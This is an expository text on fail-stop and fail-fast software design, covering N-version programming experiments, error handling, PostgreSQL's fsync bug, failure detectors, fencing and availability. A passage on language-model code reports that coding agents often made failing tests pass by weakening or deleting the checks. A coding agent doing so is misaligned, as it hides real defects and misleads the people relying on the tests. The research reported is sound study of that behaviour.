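Schneider's program copies run on separate processors, so it is reasonable to assume that their hardware fails independently, but the assumption doesn't hold for bugs. If the program counts refunds as payments, all k + 1 copies will request the same wrong total at the same moment, and the storage will accept it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that one cause makes several copies fail at once.

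Redundant copies of a component can all stop at once, even when each stops correctly. Ashmore and colleagues describe a failure at NATS, the British air traffic control provider, where a latent fault made the main flight server shut down, as designed. The standby server, which ran identical software, also shut down, and the failure affected up to 1,900 flights. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei, and the crew stopped the aircraft with manual braking about 30 feet before the end of the runway. By then, the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without anyone observing this problem.

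One remedy is N-version programming, in which N teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, voting should make system failures extremely rare.

Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and to report 241 true-or-false results on the way to that decision. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove a shared fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and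 compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher.

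About half of the 45 faults they found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for these mistakes. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

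The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avižienis, an early advocate of N-version programming who later co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, and three of his former students at UCLA. They objected that the programmers were students with no common development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Avižienis argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

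In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the students had tested their programs before the 200 tests, and that the programs failed less often than any from UCLA with a published failure rate. Their strongest point was that the critics' main UCLA experiment didn't measure independence. It counted identical faults in the source code, but two programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities did test for independence and also rejected it. One of the former students, John Kelly, was on its team.

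Mark Joseph, also a former student, raised an objection more relevant to a component that is meant to stop. He noted that voting delivers a wrong result only if the failing programs make the same error, but Knight and Leveson counted any two failures on the same input. They replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. But a fail-stop component is allowed to fail by giving no answer, so the 1,255 inputs are an upper limit on how often two programs could have agreed on a wrong answer. The true number is probably close to that limit. When researchers repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 results, the outcome was the same, which suggests that programs that failed together usually made the same error.

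Voting among the different programs did reduce failures, by a factor of about 17. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three with a vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the groups would have failed on about one in a million, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

Coding agents have made it easy to repeat the experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents from five product families, working in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common error was to compute the circle that passes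 through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting one very bad program with 10,469 failures. Voting could not remove the shared error, and about a third of the groups still failed, on 416 inputs on average and at most 419. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same with twelve language models, where voting in threes achieved 43% of the gain expected from independent failures.

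### How much diversity is worth

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the negative view of diversity that followed these experiments "somewhat unfair". They take the evidence to show that the failure probabilities of two versions can't be multiplied, but also that diversity can improve reliability considerably on average. The improvement for a particular system is hard to calculate.

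The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and that neither ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If we multiply, we expect both to fail on one input in a million. But on a hard input both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so overall they fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. This happens even though neither program influences the other in any way. Observing one program fail is evidence that the input is hard, and so makes it more likely that the other fails too. In general the probability that both fail is

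p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the programs' failure probabilities, θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that each fails on a given input, and the covariance measures how far the two programs find the same inputs hard. An assessor can estimate p₁ and p₂ by testing, but the covariance is much harder to know.

The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, built by different manufacturers with different processors. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel with different software, so the aircraft carries four programs. According to Ashmore and colleagues, Airbus treats this diversity as an additional precaution and doesn't accept lower quality in any program because of it. The diversity has helped at least once, when an air-conditioning failure and a batch of parts that could not stand the required temperatures disabled both computers of one type, and the other type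 took over. Boeing tried using separate software teams on an earlier project that led to the 777, but the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. The 777 instead gets most of its diversity from three different processors and their compilers.

Littlewood and Rushby propose pairing two very different programs instead of two similar ones. One does the full job and is too complex for anyone to believe it has no bugs, while the other does so little that it may well have none. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut the reactor down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a failure probability no worse than one in 1,000 demands. The backup is simple and hard-wired.

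For the simple backup, the useful number is the probability that it contains any design fault. Whether the complex main program fails on a given input is independent of whether the backup is perfect, so here the two probabilities can be multiplied. If the main program fails with probability 0.001 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the pair fails with probability at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main program does. Both probabilities are still estimates, and the same optimism may have influenced both, so Littlewood and Rushby add a separate argument for combining uncertain values.

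The payment service could use the same arrangement. Its main program would handle formats, currencies and reports, and a second program of a few lines would only add up the amounts in the card company's file and block the transfer if its total differed. Tests and proofs could give strong evidence that those few lines match their specification, but the specification also has to be right. If it doesn't mention refunds, the second program can implement it perfectly and still approve the wrong total.

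## Writing software that stops when it finds an error

A check protects the accounting program only if the payment service stops when the check fails. Programmers have to decide what happens after each possible error, and they are usually tempted to keep the program running. James Shore's 2004 article *Fail Fast* argues that they should instead make it fail immediately and visibly, because software that works around errors automatically ends up "failing in mysterious ways later on".

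### A missing setting

Shore's example is a missing configuration value. In the payment service, it might be the number of database connections that the service may open at once, which an administrator sets in a file. A Python programmer could read the setting in either of these ways:

```
# Version 1: guess and continue
limit = settings.get("max_connections", 10)

# Version 2: stop and name the setting
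if "max_connections" not in settings:
    raise RuntimeError("max_connections is missing from payments.conf")
limit = settings["max_connections"]
```

If the setting is missing, version 1 uses 10. Suppose the administrator mistypes the setting's name during an upgrade. The service runs normally until a busy evening weeks later, when it needs 40 connections, has only 10, and sends the total after the eight o'clock deadline. The operators examine the database, the network and the card company's file, but no message points them to the configuration file because version 1 never treated the missing value as an error.

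Version 2 stops at startup on the afternoon of the upgrade, with an error message that identifies the setting and the file, so the administrator can correct the spelling in a minute. By Gray's standard, only version 2 is fail-fast.

Some defaults are harmless. If a setting chooses the font of a printed report, and the manual promises a standard font when the setting is absent, an administrator can reasonably leave it out. A program should stop when a missing value probably means that someone made a mistake, and the mistake matters. It also helps to read every setting at start-up, so that if the program has to stop, it does so while the administrator is still at the keyboard.

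### What to assert and what to handle

An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and stops the program if it is false. Assertions suit conditions that only a bug or broken hardware could violate, such as subtotals adding up to the total. They are a poor fit for ordinary problems, such as a file that arrives late, because the programmer can foresee these and write code to handle them.

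Armstrong (2003), one of the designers of the programming language Erlang, distinguished exceptions from errors. An exception occurs when the run-time system, the software that executes the program, has no instruction for a situation. An error occurs when the programmer doesn't know what to do either. Opening a file that doesn't exist causes an exception, but it isn't an error if the programmer wrote code to handle it.

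Armstrong's example of an error comes from a program that translates instructions into numeric codes for a microprocessor. The specification assigns 1 to "load" and 2 to "store". It doesn't cover "jump", so the programmer can't write any sensible code for that instruction, and the program should terminate if it receives it. Erlang's compiler adds this behavior automatically. If the programmer lists only the two known cases, the program stops at any other instruction and includes the offending value in its error message.

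If the payment service had been written this way, its refund bug would have shown up on the first evening with a refund. For example, if each record had a type and the code had a branch only for "sale", the service would have stopped at the first refund, and someone would have had to decide what to do with refunds. The buggy version treated every record as a payment, which is also a default, though a less obvious one than the 10 connections.

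Armstrong applied the same reasoning to missing data. An early Erlang function for looking up a key in a dictionary returned either the value or "not found". Some programmers called it when the key had to be present and others when it might be absent, so readers of the code had to guess which was meant. Armstrong proposed splitting it into `fetch`, which stops the program if the key is missing, and `search`, which returns either the value or "not found". The payment service would use `fetch` for the owner's bank account number and `search` for an optional note on the transfer.

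For the payment service, the division might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The card company's file hasn't arrived by 7 p.m. | Expected. Try again every five minutes until 7:45, then stop and report. |
| The file doesn't match its checksum | Expected. Request it again, and stop if the second copy is also damaged. |
| A record has an unknown type | Stop, and name the record and the type. |
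| The subtotals don't add up to the total | Stop. Either the program has a bug or the hardware has changed a number. |
| A required setting is missing | Stop at start-up, and name the setting. |

*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a corresponding rule to handle expected failures "at the correct layer" and avoid swallowing unexpected exceptions. Swallowing an exception means catching it and continuing as if nothing had happened. The correct layer is the part of the program with enough information to choose a remedy. A function that opens files has no access to the evening's schedule, so it should pass the exception up to the code that does.

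Unexpected errors should propagate to a single handler at the outermost level. In the payment service, this handler writes the full error message to a log that survives the stop, alerts the operator and exits without sending a total. A service that computes totals for a thousand shops can place such a handler around each shop's job, so that one bad record stops only that shop's total. This is safe only if the jobs share no data in memory. If they do, a failed job may leave wrong values for the next one, so the whole service should stop.

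### Handlers that log and continue

A catch-all handler deeper in the program defeats all of this. Suppose the code that reads each record catches every exception, logs "could not read record", counts the amount as zero and goes on. If the third record is damaged, the owner gets $200. In Python a failed assertion raises an exception, so one catch-all keeps every assertion in the code it surrounds from stopping the program.

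Checking programs can hide errors in the same way. In the personal-assistant system that Wu documented, an audit counted only the checks marked "fail". A check that crashed was marked "error", so the audit ignored it and printed "all invariants hold". Wu later found 67 checks whose code was in a field that the checking program didn't read. For months, the program had run an empty string in place of each one and recorded a pass, until a deliberate violation of a new rule failed to trigger its check. If the audit had reported success only when every check passed, it would have exposed the crashed checks, but not these 67, because they were recorded as passes.

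A handler can also lose an error's cause when passing the error on. In another of Wu's incidents, a backup provider refused requests because daytime jobs had used up its free quota, and its reply included this reason. One layer of software wrapped the reply in a general error, the next never read the wrapped text, and the last kept little more than a status code. A handler that converts one error into another should therefore attach the original message.

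The best evidence of the harm such handlers do comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data on many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or lost data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error but then handled it wrongly. Incorrect error handling played a part in only 25% of the other failures.

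So the checks in these systems had mostly worked. The developers had failed to check for an error in just one case. What they did next was often careless:

- In 12 of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it.
- In 4, the handler caught far more kinds of exception than its author intended and shut down the whole cluster of machines.
- In 1, the handler contained a "TODO" comment where the remedy should have been. One user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to clean up.

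In one of the 12, HBase was splitting a large table region in two. It removed the old region's entry from its index, but the file system raised an exception before the new regions existed. The exception handler logged "split failed" and continued, and the data was lost. Logging the error helped little at the time, since log files are long. When Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the failures, the median failure printed 824 log messages, even with a minimal set-up.

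The 4 cluster shutdowns show how stopping can go wrong. HDFS keeps its data on many storage machines, which register with a central server. The registration code was supposed to exit if the software versions didn't match, but it exited on any exception, so a brief glitch at the central server shut down every storage machine. A program should stop only as much of the system as the error requires, and the code that stops it should specify which errors trigger it.

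An error report can also be wrong. In another HDFS failure, a client machine with corrupted memory found a checksum mismatch in almost every block of data it read, although the blocks were fine. The central server accepted the client's reports without checking them and marked the blocks as permanently damaged for everyone.

The 92% describes outages, not error handlers in general. Errors that developers handled correctly don't lead to bug reports, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this skews their findings. HBase alone accounts for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. Stopping would not always have been the right remedy either, since the developers fixed the HBase split by retrying it. The sample does support the narrower claim that mature systems often detect an error correctly and then fail because of the code that responds to it.

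Some of that code is easy to find automatically. Yuan and colleagues wrote a tool, Aspirator, that searches programs for the three patterns in the list above. In nine systems that had already been checked with other bug-finding tools, it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these. The tool could have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures.

### Making the stop cheap

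Programmers write handlers that continue after an error partly because stopping is disruptive. If a crash takes the whole service down for ten minutes, even a sloppy workaround looks attractive. Some designs reduce the disruption so much that a programmer can let any unexpected error end the program.

Erlang programs consist of many small processes that don't share memory, so one can crash without damaging the others. Armstrong divides them into workers, which do the job, and supervisors, which watch the workers. A worker contains no code for unforeseen errors, an approach Armstrong sums up in slogans such as "Let it crash" and "Do not program defensively". When a worker crashes, the system sends its supervisor a message with the reason, and the supervisor starts a new worker. If the supervisor is on another machine and the worker's machine fails, the supervisor's machine generates a message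 of the same form, so the same recovery code handles both software and hardware failures.

Some errors recur however often the supervisor restarts the worker, because the same bad record is still in the file. Armstrong suggests trying a simpler task in such cases. The payment service might first try to send the total with a formatted report, and after a crash send only the total. The simpler task needs simpler software, which is more likely to work. Armstrong also asks for an error log that survives any crash, so that a restart never erases the evidence of what caused it.

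Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, go further and remove the normal shutdown. Their programs stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Every program will crash sooner or later and needs recovery code anyway, so a separate shutdown procedure only adds more code that can fail. Running the recovery code at every start also helps expose bugs that stay hidden in most programs, where that code runs rarely and in unusual conditions.

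Crashing and recovering is often quicker than a clean restart, too. In an informal comparison by Candea and Fox, a Linux machine took 104 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart but 75 seconds to recover from a crash, and Windows XP took 61 seconds and 48 seconds respectively. Neither test lost important data.

To be safe to crash at any moment, a program has to keep everything that matters in a separate store, such as a database, that survives crashes itself. Every request to another component needs a time limit. The switch that stops a component has to be outside it, like the operating system's command to kill a process, so that it works even when the component's own code is stuck. Requests should also be safe to repeat, because the caller will resend any request that a crash interrupted. For example, the payment service could number its totals so that the accounting program ignores a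 second copy of Monday's total.

This design also improves assumption coverage. Candea and Fox suggest turning every detected failure into a crash, so that real failures take the one form other components are prepared to handle. They cite a clustered web server whose availability improved when researchers converted all unknown faults into crashes. Their own prototype, which restarted single components, completed 78% more requests under faults than a version without such restarts.

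Candea and Fox expected a crash-only system to handle less work per second, and didn't claim it deals with wrong data. Their method can crash a payment service that hangs, but the checks are still needed to detect that $244 should be $500.

### The failed flush in PostgreSQL

A program can detect an error and then turn it into a silent failure by applying a remedy that its programmers wrongly think will work. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, did this for about 20 years.

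When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory and copies it to the disk later. A program that needs the data on disk calls the function fsync, which forces the copying and reports whether it worked. PostgreSQL first records each change in a log and forces the log to disk. Periodically it writes the accumulated changes to its main files, calls fsync on them, and then discards the part of the log it no longer needs.

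When fsync reported a failure, PostgreSQL called it again. Linux had marked the unwritten data as written after the first attempt, so the second call had nothing to write and reported success. PostgreSQL then discarded the log, which might have held the only good copy of the data.

In March 2018, Ringer reported in *PostgreSQL's handling of fsync() errors is unsafe and risks data loss* that this had corrupted a user's data, and proposed that the database should halt when fsync reported an input/output error. Lane (2018), a leading PostgreSQL developer, began a reply, *Re*, with "Surely you jest." Lane thought Linux was at fault, because under the POSIX standard for operating systems a successful fsync clearly guaranteed that all earlier writes were complete. Ringer interpreted a successful fsync on Linux as covering only the writes since the last call, even if that call had failed.

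The developers nevertheless adopted the proposal that November. Munro (2018), in *PANIC on fsync() failure*, recorded the change, which was mostly Ringer's work. The database now stops at the first failed flush. After the restart, it repeats the writes from its log, which it hasn't discarded. An administrator can restore the old retry on systems that keep unwritten data after a failure. FreeBSD keeps it in most cases, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*. The developers also applied the change to five older versions of PostgreSQL, and MySQL and MongoDB made similar changes.

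Halting was better than retrying but didn't fully solve the problem. For the 2020 paper *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, Rebello, Patel and colleagues made single disk writes fail under three Linux file systems, and all three marked the unwritten data as written. They then emulated these behaviors for five data-management programs, each storing a single item. None handled every case correctly, and Redis didn't check whether fsync had succeeded.

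When PostgreSQL halts, it clears its own memory but not the operating system's. After restarting, it may read and accept a log entry that exists only in the operating system's memory, so a transaction that the user was told had failed takes effect. In one mode of the ext4 file system, fsync reports a failure one call late, so PostgreSQL receives a success, discards the log and can lose data without halting. Rebello and colleagues recommend that programs recover only from what is on the disk, and they think PostgreSQL's option to bypass the operating system's memory for its log may handle such failures best.

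### Code written by language models

Language models now write much of the code in which these choices arise. Their training and working conditions both favor code that runs, and swallowing an exception or inventing a default value keeps code running after an error.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found that coding agents often got rid of a test failure by weakening or deleting the check that had raised it. The study examined 660 sets of tests written by the DeepSeek model alone or by three coding agents built on it. The tests used mocks, stand-ins for other components that let a test check whether the program calls those components correctly. When the model worked alone, about 70% of its mistakes were wrong behavior in the mocks. The agents, which could run and repair their tests, made most of their mistakes in the checks (67% in Java and 82% in Python). Missing checks alone made up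 more than 44%. The study covers only one underlying model, but the comparison suggests that being able to run the code, which ought to improve it, also gives an agent a reason to remove checks.

Models also leave checks out from the start. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compared code from four models with human-written versions of the same functions and found that 43.1% of the models' code was less robust. The gap was larger for ordinary conditional checks, such as testing that a number is within its permitted range, than for exception handling. Those models are now old, so the percentage may well have changed.

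Where agents do write error handlers, tests rarely run them. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 4,882 code changes that five coding agents submitted to software projects. When agents changed code that had test files, they also changed the tests only about half the time. Error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested, with up to 86% of it untested in Java and 81% in Python. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, a test that simply ran the handler would have exposed the bug behind 23% of the catastrophic failures.

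These figures cover deleted checks, missing checks and untested handlers. They don't give the share of model-written code that swallows exceptions, so it is unclear whether models do this more often than people. Aspirator's rules would apply to code written by either. A project can have its build reject empty handlers and catch-alls, and require a person to approve any change that deletes an assertion.

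*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes several silent failures that an IBM team met while testing a memory system that lets agents learn from their own past runs. In one, a model returned an error code because it did not accept the harness's temperature setting of zero, and the harness caught the error and discarded it. Every task then "failed" after exactly one call to the model. The run still finished with a plausible log, so anyone who read only the score would have blamed the model.

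In another case, the agents wrote Python code to fetch lists from web services one page at a time. One lesson the system had saved from earlier runs was to continue until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a default limit of 20, but the service sent 5 items at a time, so the agent's code treated the first page as the last and stopped without an error. The team rewrote the lesson to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty.

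The most serious mistake may have been one that produced what looked like a finding. A bug on one code path in an IBM product kept the agent from saving new memories. A first evaluation on 50 tasks found that memory made no significant difference, and the team discovered only later that the memory store had never grown past its initial contents. After the repair, memory raised one model's success rate on 168 tasks from 87.8% to 93.2%, although another model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Jayaram and colleagues now recommend stopping with a visible error on any exception within a task, asserting a minimum number of model calls per task, and checking that the memory store grows.

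## Telling others about the stop, and recovering

Suppose a check in the payment service fails at 7:40 p.m. and the service stops, as it should. The owner gets no total that evening unless something detects the stop and another machine finishes the sum by eight. Schneider's definition of fail-stop covers both needs, since it requires a halt that others can detect and saved data they can read. Detecting the halt is often the harder part, because a machine that has lost power can't send a message, so the others have to infer the halt from its silence.

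### Heartbeats, watchdogs and timeouts

The usual method is a heartbeat, a short message that each machine sends regularly to show that it is running. *A NonStop Kernel* (Bartlett, 1981) describes the version in Tandem's operating system. Every second, each processor sends a packet to every other processor over both of the buses that connect them. Every two seconds, each processor checks whether it has received one from each of the others. If one has sent nothing, the checking processor treats it as down and cancels all messages from it. The others detect a failed processor after roughly one to four seconds, depending on when in this cycle it fails.

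A watchdog is a timer inside the machine, usually in separate hardware, that the program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and the hardware restarts the machine.

Both methods need a timeout, the length of silence that counts as a failure. Suppose the payment service normally answers within two seconds but takes 40 seconds on the busiest evening of the year. With a ten-second timeout, a second machine will take over from a healthy one that evening. With a 60-second timeout, the takeover after every real crash starts a minute late. If delays have no upper limit, no timeout is long enough to rule out a false alarm.

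### Why silence is ambiguous

A better timeout can't remove this problem, as a well-known 1985 proof shows. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered machines that have to agree on one of two options, such as whether machine A or machine B sends tonight's total. They assumed that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and that at most one machine stops. But they set no limit on how long a message or a computation may take, and they gave the machines no synchronised clocks, which rules out timeouts. A machine therefore can't tell whether another has died or is just very slow. They proved that under these conditions, any protocol that never produces conflicting decisions may run forever without reaching any decision.

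The proof first shows that some starting position leaves the outcome open. Each machine starts with a preference for A or B, and we can get from any set of preferences to any other by changing one machine's preference at a time. If the preferences alone settled the outcome, there would be two sets that differ in a single machine's preference but lead to different outcomes. But if that machine died before sending anything, the others would see the same messages in both cases and would have to make the same decision.

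The second step shows that the outcome can stay open. For the machines to decide, some single event has to settle the outcome, such as the arrival of a certain message at machine C. But C may go silent at that moment, and the others must be able to decide without it, since it may be dead. If C is only slow, its next step could still settle the outcome the other way. Fischer and colleagues use this to show that the network can always deliver the oldest waiting message in an order that leaves the outcome open. Repeating this forever gives a run in which the machines never decide, even though every message arrives and no machine fails, because they must allow for the possibility that one of them has died.

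Such a run needs an endless series of unlucky delays, and Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems may still have practical solutions. Their result means that a solution has to assume something about timing or offer a slightly weaker guarantee.

One approach is to accept a failure detector that makes mistakes. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes a detector in which each machine keeps a list of machines it suspects have crashed. If machine B hears nothing from machine A for ten seconds, it adds A to its list. If a heartbeat from A arrives later, B removes A from the list and lengthens its timeout for A, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

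Chandra and Toueg showed that machines can reach agreement with such a detector if a majority of them are working and the detector has two properties. Completeness means that, after some time, every crashed machine is permanently on at least one working machine's list. Accuracy means that, after some time, there is at least one working machine that no other working machine suspects. In practice the properties only have to hold long enough for the machines to decide. If the detector keeps making mistakes, the machines may go on without deciding, but they never reach two different decisions. In the payment example, the vote on who sends the total may come too late for the eight o'clock deadline, but A and B can't both win it.

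### Fencing off a machine that is still running

Electing a replacement isn't enough if the old component keeps working. Suppose A freezes at 7:58, just before sending the total. The others declare it dead and elect B, which sends $500. Forty seconds later A resumes where it stopped and sends $500 too. Having A first check whether it is still in charge would not help, because A could freeze between checking and sending.

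The protection, which engineers call fencing, therefore has to be outside A. The crudest form is a remotely controlled switch that cuts A's power before B starts. Another form uses a number that goes up with every takeover. If A was in charge under number 7 and B under number 8, the accounting program rejects any message marked 7 once it has received one marked 8. If A's message arrives first, the program accepts it and then has to recognise B's message as a second copy of the same evening's total.

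Some of the designs described earlier have fencing built in. Schneider's storage copies stop accepting writes after they record a failure, and Tandem's processors cancel the messages of a processor they have declared down. Chandra and Toueg discuss Isis, a distributed programming toolkit, which forces any machine wrongly suspected of having failed to crash itself. Its detector therefore appears to applications to make no mistakes, but a burst of network delays can shut down healthy machines.

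### Components that are neither working nor stopped

Heartbeats only separate machines that are running from those that have stopped, but many failures in large systems fall in between. For example, the payment service might send a heartbeat every second from a small routine that does nothing else, while the code that reads the records waits for a failing disk. Every heartbeat would then arrive on time even though the totals were all late.

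Engineers call this gray failure, which is not named after Jim Gray. In *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) use case studies from Microsoft Azure to argue that such subtle faults, rather than clean stops, cause most major availability breakdowns in cloud systems. They argue that the key feature of gray failure is differential observability, where the failure detector reports a healthy system while the applications using it have problems. Their explanation is plausible beyond Azure, because cloud providers have plenty of spare machines to replace a failed one, so lasting damage tends to come from failures that nobody has detected.

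One remedy is to monitor a component from the side of the components that use it. Huang built Panorama, which analyses the code of a large system and makes its ordinary components observe the ones they use. In the payment example, the accounting program would report that the total was late, whatever the heartbeats indicated. A simpler measure is to send the heartbeat from the code that does the real work, for instance after every hundred records.

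*Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 114 reports of slow hardware from engineers and operators at 14 institutions, including companies, universities and US national laboratories. The reports cover every major type of hardware. Vibration cut one disk's speed by three orders of magnitude, to 100 kilobytes per second. A lack of power halved the speed of some processors, and corrupted buffers slowed network cards to a few kilobits per second.

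Many of these cases began when a system handled another kind of fault. When a power supply died, the backup could not deliver enough power, so the processors slowed down. Error-correcting memory normally fixes flipped bits without anyone noticing, but in some machines bits flipped so often that the machine spent much of its time correcting them. Gunawi and colleagues therefore recommend that devices hide rare errors but report frequent ones.

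Slow hardware can also do more damage than dead hardware. In one cluster, a degraded network card kept jobs in their slots on healthy machines for so long that none were free for new jobs. Finding the causes of such slowdowns took anywhere from hours to months. In one case, a broken fan made the other fans run at full speed, and their vibration slowed the disks. In another, an operator rocking in an office chair kept knocking drives out of a storage cluster.

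The reports don't show how common such faults are. They came from engineers who remembered the incidents because the effects were severe, and each institution counted a cause once, even if it had seen it many times. Gunawi and colleagues think many more cases went unnoticed. Dong, Hua and colleagues (2025) still call the problem severe and common in *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems*.

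### One takeover, step by step

Once the other components detect a halt, something has to continue the work. Tandem used process pairs, in which a primary process does the work on one processor and a backup stands by on another. The primary sends the backup checkpoints, messages containing whatever the backup would need to carry on.

Bartlett explains the method with a program that adds a record to a file on disk. Here the program is the payment service, the record is Monday's total, and the process pair controls the disk. The file allows only one record per day. Both sides count completed requests, and both counts are 0.

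1. The payment service sends the primary a request, numbered 0, to add the record "Monday, $500".
2. The primary compares this number with its own count. They are equal, so the request is new. The primary reads the relevant block of the disk, finds no record for Monday, and sends the backup a checkpoint with the request and the new contents of the block.
3. The primary writes the block to the disk. Then its processor dies, before it can reply.
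4. Within about four seconds the other processors notice the missing heartbeats and declare that processor down. The payment service's request comes back marked as cancelled.
5. The backup becomes the new primary. It completes the operation from the checkpoint, which at worst means writing the same block a second time. It saves the result, "record added", and raises its count to 1.
6. The payment service's request goes out again, still numbered 0, this time to the new primary. Because 0 is less than 1, the new primary recognises a repeat and returns the saved result without adding anything.

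Without the count, the payment service would receive an error in step 6 because a record for Monday already existed, and would have no way to determine whether its own request had created that record. If the processor had died before sending the checkpoint, the backup would have no information about the request and would treat the repeat as new. The method handles one fault at a time, so a second fault can stop the service until the dead processor is back or the new primary has created another backup.

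Programmers found checkpoints difficult to write correctly. Gray preferred a simpler backup that keeps no record of the work in progress, combined with transactions. A transaction is a group of operations that takes effect either completely or not at all, and once it completes, its effects survive later failures. For the payment service, one transaction could cover saving the total and marking the records as counted. If the primary fails halfway through, the system uses a log to undo the partial changes, and the backup starts the job again from the original request. The programmer only has to write a module that stops when it finds an error.

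The log has to survive the crash, so it needs stable storage, usually two disks with the same contents. Tandem's customers lost both disks of a pair 19 times in over 100 million disk-hours, and 12 of those cases involved new products with recurring problems. Transactions can undo changes to the service's own data, but they can't bring back money that the accounting program has already transferred, so the service should send the total only after the transaction has completed.

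### What a fast takeover is worth

Availability is the share of time for which a system gives correct service when users need it. Gray computes it from the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Suppose the payment service fails once a year, which is 525,600 minutes.

| Repair takes | Calculation | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Ninety minutes | 525,600 / 525,690 | 99.983% |
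| One second | 31,536,000 / 31,536,001 | 99.999997% |

The second service fails as often as the first but is unavailable for 1/5,400 as long. With ninety-minute repairs, the first would have to fail only once in 5,400 years to match it. A component that stops at every detected error can therefore still be part of a highly available system.

In 1985, Gray estimated that an outage of a large conventional system lasted 90 minutes. An operator needed three minutes to decide on a restart and five more to save a copy of memory for later analysis. The operating system was running again by minute 12 and the database by minute 17. Reconnecting a large network of terminals took until minute 70, and users needed another 20 minutes to get back to work. One such outage every two weeks, a common rate for well-managed systems then, gives 99.6% availability.

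The time to repair includes the time to notice the failure. With Tandem's heartbeats, recovering from a dead processor in one second would be lucky, but even four seconds gives 99.99999% availability. A process that detects its own error and signals it can hand over within milliseconds. But if, once a year, a slow disk delays every total for a month before anyone finds it, availability falls to about 92%.

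The formula also doesn't account for when an outage happens. A ninety-minute outage at noon would not affect the shop's owner, but one starting at 7:30 would mean a missed deadline. An outage log would also show no downtime for the evening when the service promptly sent $244.

### Why computers stopped in 1985

Gray's figures come from reports of system failures that Tandem received over seven months. The reports covered more than 2,000 systems and over 1,300 years of combined operation, and included 166 failures, or about one per system every 7.8 years. Gray estimated from interviews with customers that only about half of all failures had been reported, so the actual rate would be about one every 3.8 years. Conventional systems typically failed every week or two.

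About a third of the failures came from new products that still had recurring problems. Gray left these out, along with failures of disks that had no duplicate, and classified the other 107:

| Cause | Share | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 42% | Maintenance, 25% |
| Software | 25% | Tandem's own software, 21% |
| Hardware | 18% | Disks, 7% |
| Environment | 14% | Power, 9% |
| Unknown | 3% | |

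The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, and some are guesses. Gray suspected that operators often didn't report their own mistakes, and that customers reported only about 30% of the failures in their own programs. He also had only circumstantial evidence for most of the maintenance cases, since he blamed maintenance whenever a system failed while someone was working on it.

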